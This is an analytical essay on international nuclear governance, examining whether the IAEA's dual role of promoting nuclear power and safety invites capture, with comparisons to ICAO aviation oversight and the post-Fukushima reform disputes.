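Most governments got their nuclear technology outside the IAEA, so they could easily avoid its conditions. Those that seriously wanted nuclear power worked with the countries that sold it. Findlay recounts that possible recipients showed little interest in early American and Soviet offers of nuclear material through the agency because they preferred to deal directly with the supplying country. The United States trained foreign scientists and donated or subsidised research reactors, partly to help it sell power reactors later, and the Soviet Union soon had similar programmes.

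The agency's aid is also small compared with the decisions it might influence. According to GAO, the programme paid out just over $93 million to 122 countries and territories in 2007, an average of about $760,000 each. That amount is useful to a cancer clinic or a radiation laboratory, but a power reactor costs billions. A government that has chosen a reactor and found a seller is unlikely to change its plans to keep its technical cooperation projects.

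Direct suppliers can support safety by setting conditions of their own, and some already urge their customers to invite IAEA reviews. They also have far more to withhold than the agency does. But suppliers compete. If one insists on a strong regulator before it delivers a reactor and another does not, a government in a hurry may buy from the less demanding one. Conditions would be much more effective if all the main suppliers adopted them.

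The Chemical Weapons Convention partly solves this problem. Under Article XI, which resembles the IAEA's bargain, parties promise to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and scientific information for permitted purposes, and not to maintain trade restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the convention. But other parts of the convention penalise states that stay out. Since 2000, for example, it has barred parties from trading with non-parties in Schedule 2 chemicals, which could be used to make weapons but also have some industrial uses. Because this rule binds almost every country, a state outside the convention cannot simply find another supplier. The IAEA has no comparable rule cutting off nuclear trade with countries that ignore its safety standards.

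### Whether assistance changes what states do

The best-known statistical research on nuclear assistance is about weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries which received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. He argued that civilian help gives a country knowledge and trained people, which make a weapons programme look more feasible when its leaders feel threatened. He thought that even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists, could have this effect.

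Fuhrmann's data covered agreements between states. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which they call the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. They tested whether receiving this aid predicted a state's decision to seek nuclear weapons, controlling for other factors thought to affect that decision. Aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel) significantly predicted decisions to seek weapons since 1972.

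It is hard to know whether the aid caused these decisions. A government that already wants a bomb, or wants the option of building one later, has a reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but leaders' private intentions are difficult to measure.

Other researchers doubt that civilian cooperation has the effect Fuhrmann describes. Hymans (2011), in a case study of Yugoslavia under Tito, argues that cooperation may often hamper the growth of developing countries' capacity to build weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that nuclear energy programmes make countries technically more able to build weapons, but argues that they also make secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more costly. He attributes these restraints largely to policymakers who expected proliferation and acted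 to prevent it, so they may have helped keep their own prediction from coming true. Miller studied energy programmes in general, not the IAEA's aid, so his findings do not directly contradict Brown and Kaplow's.

All of this research measures proliferation, not safety. It gives a reason to be careful about assistance, but it cannot show whether the membership argument is right about safety.

GAO planned to assess how far technical cooperation had improved the safety and security of nuclear installations around the world, and it chose a sample of projects to examine. It dropped this part of the study because the IAEA did not let it interview the officials who oversaw those projects.

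Findlay describes a 2010 review by the agency's internal oversight office, which found that technical cooperation projects mostly achieved their objectives and that failures usually came from weak national commitment or badly timed policy decisions. Projects were more likely to have lasting results if they focused on creating key national institutions. This gives some support to the idea that aid can make compliance easier, since a working regulator is such an institution. But the review covered projects of all kinds, and a project can meet its objectives without making a country much safer. For example, a course that aims to train twenty inspectors meets its objective even if half of them then leave for other jobs.

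Better records would help show what IAEA assistance achieves. IAEA officials told GAO that the performance measures they adopted in 2002 did not track results such as the number of new regulations countries issued. GAO also found that the IAEA did not systematically check whether host countries had kept projects going after they were completed.

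## Safety as a condition of an industry's growth

Even if aid gives the IAEA little influence over how states run their reactors, a promoter of nuclear power has its own reason to want safety, because an accident at one plant can turn voters and governments against every plant. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General at the time of the Fukushima accident, made this argument to a ministerial conference in June 2011. According to the IAEA's text of his speech, he said that the accident had "badly shaken" public confidence and that it was therefore imperative for all countries to adopt the strictest safety measures.

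The argument works only if accidents do serious damage to the industry. They have done so, though probably less than people often assume.

### What three accidents did to nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US utilities ordered no reactors that year, and five companies dropped plans for nine plants after the accident, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. But annual orders had already fallen from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978. General Electric, which had not built the damaged reactor, had received no orders since 1975. The average time to build a plant had also grown, from about seven years in 1970 to twelve.

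Other figures also suggest that nuclear power's decline began before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculated that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, dates the worldwide decline in new nuclear construction to 1975. The accident may still have made a recovery much harder. Koomey (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?*, found no US construction permits after 1979 in records covering the next three decades.

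The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine set back nuclear power in other countries. Italians voted against it in a referendum the next year, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that the accident slowed growth in the number of plants worldwide, mainly because construction took longer in democracies. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large reserves of fossil fuels, which Qian takes as evidence that rival energy companies influenced policy.

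These findings create two problems for the growth argument. A promoter has less to fear from an accident in a country whose government can ignore public opinion. Qian also found that the delays kept older, less safe plants running longer, so the public reaction that is supposed to make the industry careful may have made some plants more dangerous.

After Fukushima in 2011, Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors almost immediately, and it closed the last three in April 2023. In an Italian referendum in June 2011, about 94% of voters rejected a return to nuclear power. Governments elsewhere mostly continued their nuclear programmes. In September 2011 Amano told the IAEA's General Conference that a few newcomer countries had cancelled or revised their plans and others were waiting, but that most were going ahead (IAEA, 2011). He expected the number of reactors worldwide, then 432, to rise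 by 90 to 350 by 2030. This was slower growth than the agency had previously projected, and most of it would be in countries such as China and India.

China did keep building reactors and now has more than fifty. But closures elsewhere have kept the world total well below even Amano's low projection. An accident can evidently end the industry in one country while hardly changing another country's plans, so a promoter's loss depends a great deal on which country's industry it promotes.

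### How much safety a promoter would want

An example with invented numbers shows how far the promoter's interest in safety extends. Suppose a nuclear accident would cost the industry 60 in destroyed plants and lost orders, and everyone else 240 in illness, evacuated towns and contaminated farmland. A safety measure, which the industry would pay for, would cut the probability of an accident from 3% to 1%.

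The measure reduces the industry's expected loss by 2% of 60, or 1.2, and society's expected loss, which includes the industry's, by 2% of 300, or 6. A promoter that considers only the industry's interests will therefore support the measure if it costs less than 1.2.

| Cost of the measure | Is it worthwhile for the industry? | Is it worthwhile for society? |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
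| Between 1.2 and 6 | No | Yes |
| More than 6 | No | No |

If the measure costs 3, for example, society gains 3 overall but the industry loses 1.8. A promoter could therefore oppose the measure while sincerely believing that safety is essential for growth.

The disagreement shrinks if the industry has to pay for more of the damage. If the law made it compensate outsiders for 100 of their losses, its own loss from an accident would rise to 160, and the promoter would support measures costing up to 3.2. Liability law can thus provide some of the incentive for safety that defenders of mixed mandates hope will come from a promoter's self-interest.

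People who want more spending on safety sometimes compare its cost with the full cost of an accident. In *The Fukushima Accident* (2011), the International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG), which advises the IAEA's Director General, noted that only about 9% of the agency's regular budget went to safety and security, and that additional safety work would probably cost a small fraction of what a severe accident would. That may be a good reason to look for more money, but it doesn't show that a given measure is worth buying, which also depends on how much the measure reduces the probability of an accident. In the example, society would only break even on a measure costing 6, even though that is just 2% of the cost of the accident.

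The example also helps explain why an agency might need a safety function. If promoters wanted every worthwhile safety measure, a mandate to promote the technology would be enough. A safety function is valuable mainly because it gives officials a reason to count the 240 that falls on other people. The growth argument does not show that officials will count it when they are also responsible for growth.

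### Why promoters may do less than this

A promoter may not support even measures costing less than 1.2, partly because nuclear accidents are rare and officials' terms are short. Suppose the probabilities in the example cover thirty years, the risk is spread evenly, and the deciding official leaves after four years. Only about 0.16 of the industry's expected gain of 1.2 comes during those four years, while the full cost is due immediately. Twenty-five years passed between Chernobyl and Fukushima, so an official who neglected safety in 1990 could have retired after a successful career before anything went wrong.

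This problem is smaller if officials stay long or care about what happens after they leave. IAEA Directors General have four-year terms, but ElBaradei served three. Permanent staff may also have spent their whole careers hoping that nuclear power would succeed.

Promoters can also gain from making an industry look safe without making it safer. Most people cannot assess a plant's equipment, so they judge nuclear power by accidents, news reports and what officials tell them. A promoter that publishes a list of corroded pipes may frighten the public even if the operator then replaces them all, whereas keeping quiet does the promoter no harm unless a pipe fails.

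Amano's response to Fukushima is some evidence against this suspicion. He proposed that the agency review one nuclear plant in ten, chosen at random, over about three years, and that all member states receive the reports and recommendations. He argued that operators would take more care if they knew any plant might face a review. These were demanding proposals from the head of an agency that promotes nuclear power, but he made them when the public was alarmed and openness was probably the best way to regain its trust. A promoter has much less reason to propose such reviews after twenty years without a major accident. Amano's plan also needed states to consent in advance, and the action plan that the agency's Board approved that September left reviews voluntary.

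A company may also rely on others to protect the industry's reputation. Suppose ten equal companies would share the industry's loss of 60, and a safety measure that costs the owner of one plant 1 would bring the industry a benefit of 1.2. The owner will refuse to pay, because its own share of the benefit is only 0.12, even though the companies together would gain more than the measure costs. In practice the owner would lose more than the others, since it would also lose its plant, but its carelessness would still harm them.

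A promoter might improve safety because it cares about the whole industry and would want a safety measure even when the plant's owner did not. But it would need some way to make the owner pay for the measure, and the IAEA can only advise.

### The industry's own inspectors

Nuclear companies have tried to deal with this problem themselves. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn one another's grades, so a bad grade is embarrassing. It also raises the company's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes grades into account when it sets them.

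US plants became more reliable in the decades after INPO's founding, but it is hard to know how much INPO contributed. The thesis *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes how the federal government adopted stricter inspections and safety rules after the accident, while the industry was creating its own bodies. Companies may also have taken INPO more seriously because they wanted to avoid even stricter federal rules. If so, INPO's success depended partly on a regulator with powers that the IAEA does not have.

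After Chernobyl, operators extended the idea to the rest of the world by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. WANO sends teams of engineers from member companies to review other members' plants and circulates reports of what has gone wrong. INSAG called WANO the most important of the operators' networks and its reports very useful. But WANO shares them only with operators, and INSAG wanted regulators and others to have a similar source of information. INSAG also found "little apparent progress" in reducing risks by learning from other countries' experience.

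Confidentiality probably makes operators more willing to admit mistakes, but outsiders cannot easily check whether the operators correct them. Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of the Fukushima plant, was a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). We cannot infer from the accident there how many others WANO may have prevented.

Airlines publish clearer figures for a similar arrangement. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body for more than 370 airlines, keeps a registry of airlines that have had its safety audit, which includes every member that can undergo the audit. In 2025, airlines on the registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 2.55, according to IATA (2026). The audit may not have caused much of this difference. Careful airlines are more likely to seek an audit, and airlines outside the registry may use worse airports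 or fly more turboprops, which had about four times the accident rate of jets that year.

### Aviation's mixed mandate

Civil aviation is the strongest case for the growth argument. The 1944 Chicago Convention gives the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, a mixed mandate. Article 44 lists nine aims (United Nations, 1948). One is to ensure the "safe and orderly growth of international civil aviation". Two others are to promote flight safety and to promote the development of civil aeronautics generally.

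Safety is one of ICAO's stated objectives, but Article II of the IAEA's Statute does not include it among the IAEA's. The phrase "safe and orderly growth" in Article 44 of the Chicago Convention suggests that the drafters wanted a particular kind of growth. But Article 44 does not rank its aims, which leaves room for goal ambiguity.

ICAO's main tool is its standards. A chapter by Heffernan and Schwartz in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies of international institutions, explains how ICAO makes them. Expert panels draft a standard, and ICAO's Council can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. It then takes effect unless a majority of member states object within three months. A state can still declare that it will depart from the standard. ICAO has used this process in areas such as collision-warning systems, flight recorders and the transport of dangerous goods.

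Since 1999 ICAO has also audited how well states oversee aviation safety. The audits began after accidents rose in the late 1980s and 1990s, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. The auditors assess governments rather than airlines, using a list of up to 790 questions on matters such as whether the state has suitable aviation laws and trains its inspectors. The state's score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

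Among 159 states, the average audit score rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. The score for having qualified technical staff rose the most, by almost 15 points, while the score for resolving known safety problems rose by only two points, to 57%. States seem to have found it easier to train inspectors than to act on what inspectors find. When ICAO compared states' latest audits with their previous ones, it found that the score had risen in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fallen in 39, by an average of 15.

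Accident investigation had the lowest score of any area, at 56%. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the reports that the convention requires on accidents from 2019 to 2023. The figure ranged from 19% in Africa to 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States. Every airline would benefit from knowing why a plane crashed, but the government that must publish the report may have to admit that its own airport or regulator was at fault.

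Flying has nevertheless become extremely safe. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports these figures from a paper by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | – |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
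| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Accident figures vary a lot from year to year because a few crashes can change them. ICAO counted 1.87 accidents per million departures in 2023 and 2.56 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025). In July 2026 it reported that the rate had fallen to 2.2 in 2025. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387, 260 of them in a single accident. IATA, which defines accidents differently, counted 1.32 per million flights in 2025.

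### How much of the credit belongs to ICAO

Aviation grew enormously and became much safer under an agency responsible for both growth and safety. This makes it hard to argue that a mixed mandate always ruins safety, though it is less clear that the mandate helped.

The risk of dying on a flight was already halving about every decade before ICAO's audits began. ICAO's report on the audits compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number expected if the accident rate had stayed at the lowest level it reached between 1975 and 1999. This exaggerates the change after 1999, because the rate would probably have kept falling anyway. ICAO also attributes part of the improvement to better technology and other measures. But the biggest improvement in Barnett's figures came between 2008 and 2017, after ICAO had audited most states, so the audits may well have contributed.

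ICAO has also reported that states with better audit scores tend to have lower accident rates, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. But richer countries can usually afford both better inspectors and better runways, so this correlation would probably appear even if the audits had no effect.

National regulators deserve a good deal of the credit, partly because they can punish states that ignore ICAO's standards, while ICAO has no enforcement power. Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether other countries' regulators meet ICAO standards since 1992. ICAO's own audits began seven years later. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new services to the United States until it restored the country's rating in September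 2023. The European Union bans airlines that it considers seriously unsafe. These governments can withhold access to a market that airlines need, and ICAO gives them an agreed standard for deciding when to do so.

Barnett's suggested reasons for the improvement include collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of US agencies, but not ICAO. That may be a little unfair, since ICAO wrote standards for the collision-avoidance systems. Manufacturers sell the same aircraft around the world, so equipment that they install at the factory also protects passengers in countries with weak regulators. Insurers pay for crashes and can charge careless airlines more. Even so, between 2018 and 2022, passengers in the least safe of Barnett's three groups of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. Good aircraft evidently do not fully make up for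 problems such as poor maintenance or oversight, and much of ICAO's work is helping states to improve these.

A mixed mandate most plausibly helps in international aviation, because an airline can fly abroad only if other countries accept its aircraft and its pilots' licences. Common safety standards therefore directly help the industry to grow. A nuclear plant stays in one country and can sell electricity without foreign regulators' approval, so the IAEA's standards do much less for the growth of nuclear power than ICAO's do for aviation.

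Airlines also have stronger reasons to care about accidents than reactor owners do. Most people who die in a plane crash are the airline's own customers and staff, whereas a reactor accident can harm millions of people who never chose to deal with the plant's owner. Accidents are also much more common in aviation (ICAO counted 85 for 2025), so airline executives and officials are likely to see the results of their decisions while they are still in their jobs.

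If this explanation is right, ICAO should do worse when aviation harms people who are neither passengers nor staff. Its record on climate change fits this. Heffernan and Schwartz recount that the European Union became impatient with ICAO's slow progress on aircraft emissions and created its own scheme, which would have covered foreign airlines. ICAO then agreed on a compromise that is voluntary until 2027, and China and Russia declined to join the voluntary phase. Climate change is a hard problem for any international body, though, and governments disagree about how much poorer countries should pay. ICAO has set limits on aircraft noise, even though noise mostly harms people on the ground. But people near airports can object to new runways and night flights, so noise, unlike carbon dioxide, can directly limit the industry's growth.

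## Whether an agency without enforcement power is worth capturing

Companies have good reason to court national nuclear regulators, which can usually close their plants. The IAEA cannot license a reactor, fine its owner or shut it down, so defenders of its mixed mandate argue that the nuclear industry would gain little by influencing it. Enthusiasm for nuclear power might make the agency's staff lenient, but on this argument their leniency could not excuse a company from any requirement.

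Some regulators were content with this division of powers. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, André-Claude Lacoste, head of France's nuclear regulator, played down the idea of an international watchdog. He said national authorities were "probably the only system" that could effectively close installations, according to AFP's *Watchdogs urge completion of post-Fukushima checks* (2011).

### How little the agency can require

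The IAEA can require compliance with its safety standards only in projects it assists. Hibbs recounts that its founders' generation expected the agency to inspect plants for safety, much as it inspects nuclear material. No treaty obliged states to accept such inspections, and the agency gave up the plan in the 1970s. It also tried, as early as the 1960s, to make its standards legally binding, but the Board has never agreed.

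In March 2011, during the Fukushima crisis, Amano told the Board that media misconceptions about the agency's role had fuelled some of the criticism of its response (IAEA, *Introductory Statement to Board of Governors*, 2011). He said the IAEA was not a "nuclear safety watchdog" because states applied safety measures voluntarily and the agency's role was "supportive". He also suggested that this role might need another look.

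To get the agency more authority without a new treaty, he proposed that June to review one plant in ten at random. States would agree in advance to reviews of all their plants. According to the IAEA's text of his speech, he also proposed follow-up missions to make sure operators acted on the recommendations.

Member states removed most of this over the summer. The agency had circulated three drafts of an action plan by late August, according to Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011). It had already dropped the one-in-ten target and the random selection. Countries would still "commit to periodically invite peer reviews" under the second draft, but the third only "strongly encouraged" them "to voluntarily host" reviews. The Board approved the plan by consensus on 13 September, and Switzerland called it "a considerable step backwards", according to AFP's *Post-Fukushima UN 'action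 plan' approved* (2011).

Amano defended the result later that month, when all 151 member states endorsed the plan. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* (2011), he argued that greater transparency would give states more incentive to carry it out "and to be seen to do so". In effect, he hoped that the risk of embarrassment would partly substitute for enforcement.

In December 2013, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety requiring countries to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. Countries would also have to apply these objectives to existing plants when looking for safety improvements.

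Most objections to the proposal concerned existing plants. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs 2015) explains that the United States and other countries with older reactors expected to have to close them, because modern safety features would cost too much or would not fit. The convention allows a two-thirds majority to adopt an amendment, which takes effect once three-quarters of the parties ratify it. But the parties agreed to decide by consensus, so a few opponents could block the proposal.

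On 9 February 2015 the parties adopted the Vienna Declaration instead. The declaration, reproduced in the IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland to amend the Convention* (2015), has similar objectives for new plants, but existing plants need only "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements. National rules are to take the IAEA's safety standards into account. None of this is legally binding, but the parties promised to report on the improvements they planned for existing plants so that other countries could question them. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and now the IAEA's Director General, proposed the compromise.

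### Diplomats between the agency and the industry

Findlay gives another reason to doubt that companies have captured the IAEA. Its members are governments, not reactor vendors or operators. Diplomats dominate its governance, and its senior officials are not mostly nuclear scientists and engineers. The industry's views reach the agency largely through national representatives. Findlay regrets this distance in safety and security matters, presumably because operators have knowledge the agency needs.

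A nuclear company that wants a favour from the IAEA usually has to persuade its own government first, which must then persuade other governments, and either attempt may fail.

The industry is closer to the agency in the technical committees that write safety standards. ENISS, which represents nuclear operators in 16 European countries, made a cooperation agreement with the IAEA in 2007 to strengthen the industry's input (ENISS, 2016). It comments on draft standards and attends the agency's safety standards committees as an observer. When the agency revised its requirements after Fukushima, ENISS joined the working group that dealt with comments on the new text. One of its stated purposes is to ensure that the operators' position is "effectively represented".

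Reactor operators have a legitimate role in drafting voluntary standards because they can tell a committee, for example, that a valve it wants inspected every month is inside a sealed, radioactive room. But they also evidently think the wording of these standards is worth a good deal of their time.

### What the industry could still gain

An industry can gain from lobbying an agency that has no enforcement power, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new safety rule would cost the industry 100 if every state adopted it, but only one state in ten follows the agency's advice. If the states are of equal size, blocking the rule saves the industry 10, compared with 100 if the rule were binding. If lobbying costs 4 and has an even chance of success, it saves the industry 5 on average, for a net gain of 1.

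The industry might do better to wait and lobby only the state that decides to adopt the rule. But by then that state's regulator could defend the rule as an international standard, which might make it harder to defeat.

One in ten is probably too low for many of the IAEA's standards. ENISS writes that states often use them as the basis of national regulations. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation describes a looser use in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*. It says that countries use the standards in different ways, and that Britain compared its own safety principles with them during a review. Either way, the wording a committee chooses in Vienna can affect what national regulators require.

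The Vienna Declaration calls for "reasonably practicable" improvements at old plants, and European Union law uses a similar test. If a regulator decides that a new filter for radioactive gases is reasonably practicable, the plant's owner may have to buy it. In 2016 ENISS said that helping to define the term was one of its main upcoming tasks. It was working on the European rules, but operators everywhere have the same interest in a narrow definition.

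The agency's procedures offer some protection against hidden influence. The *DPP DS558 Comments Resolution Table* (2025), which includes comments ENISS sent that May, records whether the IAEA accepted each reviewer's proposal and gives reasons for any change or rejection. Outsiders can therefore look for a pattern of concessions to operators. They are less likely to match the operators' effort, since families who live near reactors rarely employ anyone to read such drafts. When an association of European regulators asked for views on its own draft safety requirements in 2013, a third of the 142 comments it received came from ENISS.

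Companies and governments can also benefit from an IAEA visit. Hibbs notes that if a state refuses to host a review, its people may conclude that it has something to hide. A state that accepts one can tell them that foreign experts have looked at its plant. That reassurance is useful to the government even though the experts cannot close the plant, and more useful if their findings are mild. A minister who wants to keep an old reactor running might quote one favorable sentence from the report and leave out twenty recommendations.

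Reviews without enforcement power have given false reassurance before. Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) criticise one another's safety reports every three years. Japan stated in its 2010 report that "Japan has ensured implementation of the CNS". Hibbs writes that, in retrospect, Japan appears to have fallen short on the independence of its regulator and the siting of its plants. He doesn't attribute this to industry pressure on the reviewers, but a company that wanted to avoid expensive changes would have found such an assurance useful.

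Forecasts can also be worth influencing, since a vendor can show a hesitant government an official projection of rapid growth. The agenda can be worth influencing as well, because it determines which problems the agency takes up and which proposals reach the Board. By the time the Board met in September 2011, the text no longer included random reviews, so no government had to explain in a vote why it opposed them.

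Defenders therefore have difficulty arguing both that the IAEA's standards greatly improve safety and that nobody would bother to weaken them, because standards that greatly improve safety must change what plants do, and some companies will want to weaken those. Defenders can answer by pointing to safety work that costs the industry little. For example, an engineer who learns a better way to test backup generators makes a plant safer, and companies have little reason to object. Much of the agency's training and exchange of information may be like this. This answer is much weaker for expensive changes, such as rebuilding parts of an old reactor.

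### Whether the weakness is itself a result of influence

Governments repeatedly chose to deny the IAEA enforcement power, and many of those that argued for this had nuclear industries. If they did so to protect those industries, the agency's weakness is poor evidence that it is free of industry influence. The industry would have had no need to influence the agency's staff, because governments had already limited what the agency could do.

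The events of 2011 fit this suspicion fairly well. Diplomats told AFP that the proposals had become weaker mainly because of US pressure. Reuters named the United States, India, Pakistan and China among the countries that stressed the role of national authorities. *'Too weak'* (Kimball 2011) adds Russia to those that wanted to leave safety regulation to national governments. All five had nuclear power plants. Russia's position is odd because, according to Hibbs, it had joined Switzerland right after the accident in proposing compulsory reviews and standards.

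Costs mattered in the dispute over the Swiss amendment. Hans Wanner, Switzerland's top nuclear safety official, said many countries feared "massive additional costs" at older plants, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. He called the resistance "mainly politically motivated".

There is also some evidence that companies took part. The American AP1000 reactor is designed to keep a melted core inside the reactor vessel, while the French EPR and the Russian VVER-1000 have a "core catcher" outside it. A detailed international rule might have favoured one design over the others. Hibbs writes that vendors urged their governments to ensure that the convention's requirements would not make the vendors' technology non-compliant or give competitors a special advantage. He says only that this may have affected the responses of important nuclear countries.

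But opponents of the amendment also had arguments that did not depend on protecting an industry. Dahl reports in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* that the US thought the amendment would take many years to come into force and that some parties might never ratify it. A State Department official compared it to putting "a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen". The worry about delay was reasonable, since a 2005 amendment to another nuclear treaty, on the physical protection of nuclear material, was still not in force ten years later.

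Hibbs mentions two further objections to international regulation. A minimum standard may be hard to raise once governments write it into law, and a powerful international body could blur the principle that each state is responsible for the plants on its territory. If an operator and two regulators each assume that someone else has checked the emergency pumps, stronger regulation could make a plant less safe.

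Countries that supported strict rules may also have been acting in their own interest. France, which exports reactors, wanted tougher international action in 2011. By 2015 its utilities were spending about four times as much on safety upgrades as American ones, according to industry estimates cited by Bloomberg. A binding rule would probably have cost French companies little extra and their American competitors a lot. Germany and Switzerland had decided to give up nuclear power, so they had less to lose from expensive requirements than countries that planned to run old reactors for decades.

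The agency's greatest gains in safety came after Chernobyl, when states agreed to three new conventions. Hibbs attributes this to the size of the disaster, which cost the Soviet Union its political leverage. States resisted more effectively after the less severe accidents in the United States and Japan. If states had weighed only the merits of international rules, the bargaining position of the country that had the accident should not have mattered so much.

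This is good evidence that countries with nuclear industries helped keep the IAEA weak, and that the cost to those industries was one of their reasons. There is weaker evidence that companies pushed them to do so. Governments often refuse to let international bodies inspect or overrule them, even when no company stands to gain.

### Capture by firms and capture by states

An example of capture by firms would be operators persuading a standards committee to drop a useful test because it would interrupt their electricity sales. Governments capture the agency if they use their votes, money or diplomatic weight to protect their own reactors or exports at the expense of public safety.

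Capture by states is harder to recognise because governments are supposed to control the IAEA. They sit on its Board and pay for its work, but they are also responsible for the plants it reviews. When the United States opposed compulsory reviews, it was both one of the governments in charge of the agency and the country with the most reactors to review. Calling such a decision capture requires some evidence that the government put its industry first. A government that opposes international inspections because it thinks they would waste scarce engineers may be mistaken, but it is still trying to serve the public.

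States can influence promotion as well as safety. Findlay cites Greg Schulte, a former US ambassador to the IAEA, who credited the "Friends of Nuclear Energy" (China, France, India, Russia and the United States) with getting the agency to assist would-be nuclear power countries again. By Schulte's account, a few governments changed what the agency worked on without needing to bribe or deceive anyone.

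Findlay's point about diplomats is therefore a stronger argument against the risk of capture by firms than by states, though it is incomplete even for firms. When reactor vendors asked their governments to protect their designs, diplomats could turn a commercial request into a national position. Other delegations have to negotiate with an ambassador, even if they may dismiss a company's lobbyist. Still, governments have other interests, such as cheap electricity and good relations with their neighbours, so they will not pass on everything a vendor wants.

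Splitting the IAEA into a promotion agency and a safety agency might reduce capture by firms, because safety staff would no longer have colleagues whose success depends on new reactors. The split would do much less about capture by states, because the same governments would probably sit on both boards. The Swiss amendment, for example, failed under a convention that deals only with safety.

In 2011, too, the pressure for weaker rules came from member states, which rejected the reviews Amano wanted, and not from the agency's promotional side. This supports the claim that promotion and safety can coexist in one agency, at least just after a major accident. The argument does not depend on the agency being too weak to be worth influencing.

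### How the protection fades

If weakness protects an agency from capture, each new power removes some of that protection. To see how quickly, suppose the hypothetical rule from earlier would also prevent harm worth 300 to the public if every state followed it.

| Share of states that follow the rule | What the industry saves by blocking it | Harm to the public that the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
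| One in ten | 10 | 30 |
| Half | 50 | 150 |
| All | 100 | 300 |

Capturing the agency can become more valuable even if it gains no formal power. If banks refused to finance reactors that did not meet its standards, a rule that a tenth of the world's states followed might come to be followed by half of them. Blocking the rule would then be worth five times as much, even with the IAEA's Statute unchanged. Amano's random reviews would have had a similar effect, because they would have given operators more reason to want lenient reviewers.

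The argument that the IAEA is too weak to be worth capturing therefore does not show that a mixed mandate would be safe for an agency with real power, such as control over the supply of AI chips. A stronger agency would need other protections, including limits on staff taking jobs in the industry and rules that keep promotional managers out of safety decisions.

Keeping an agency weak to avoid capture can also prevent less harm than giving it power and accepting some capture. In the example, a weak agency that nobody influences prevents harm worth 30. If every state had to follow the agency's rules and the industry blocked half of them, the agency would still prevent harm worth 150 per rule on average. This advantage could disappear if capture produces a lax rule that states treat as sufficient. A country that would have required a higher sea wall might then build only to the international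 standard, and its people could be less safe than if the agency had no power.

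## What national regulators with mixed mandates show

National regulators have enforcement power that the IAEA lacks, and several have also had a duty to help the industry they regulated. Their records are a hard test of whether one agency can do both jobs, because a regulator's lenient decision can lead directly to a licence.

### Why officials might favour growth

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often get the regulation they want because they are better organised than the people who bear its costs. Suppose a safety rule would cost five reactor owners $4 million each and would be worth $5 each to ten million people. The rule is worth adopting because its benefits total $50 million and its costs $20 million. But each owner has good reason to spend a few hundred thousand dollars fighting it, while hardly anyone will spend an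 afternoon defending $5. The regulator will therefore hear from the owners' engineers every week but almost never from the public.

This argument applies to any regulator, including one whose only duty is safety. A mixed mandate also gives an official who gives way to an owner an excuse, because the law requires him to help the industry. But if organised pressure is the main problem, removing the promotional duty will leave most of that pressure in place.

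Officials may also neglect safety even when nobody is pressing them to. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others. For example, a school that pays teachers by test scores may raise scores but make pupils less curious. Holmström and Milgrom suggested weakening the rewards, or giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

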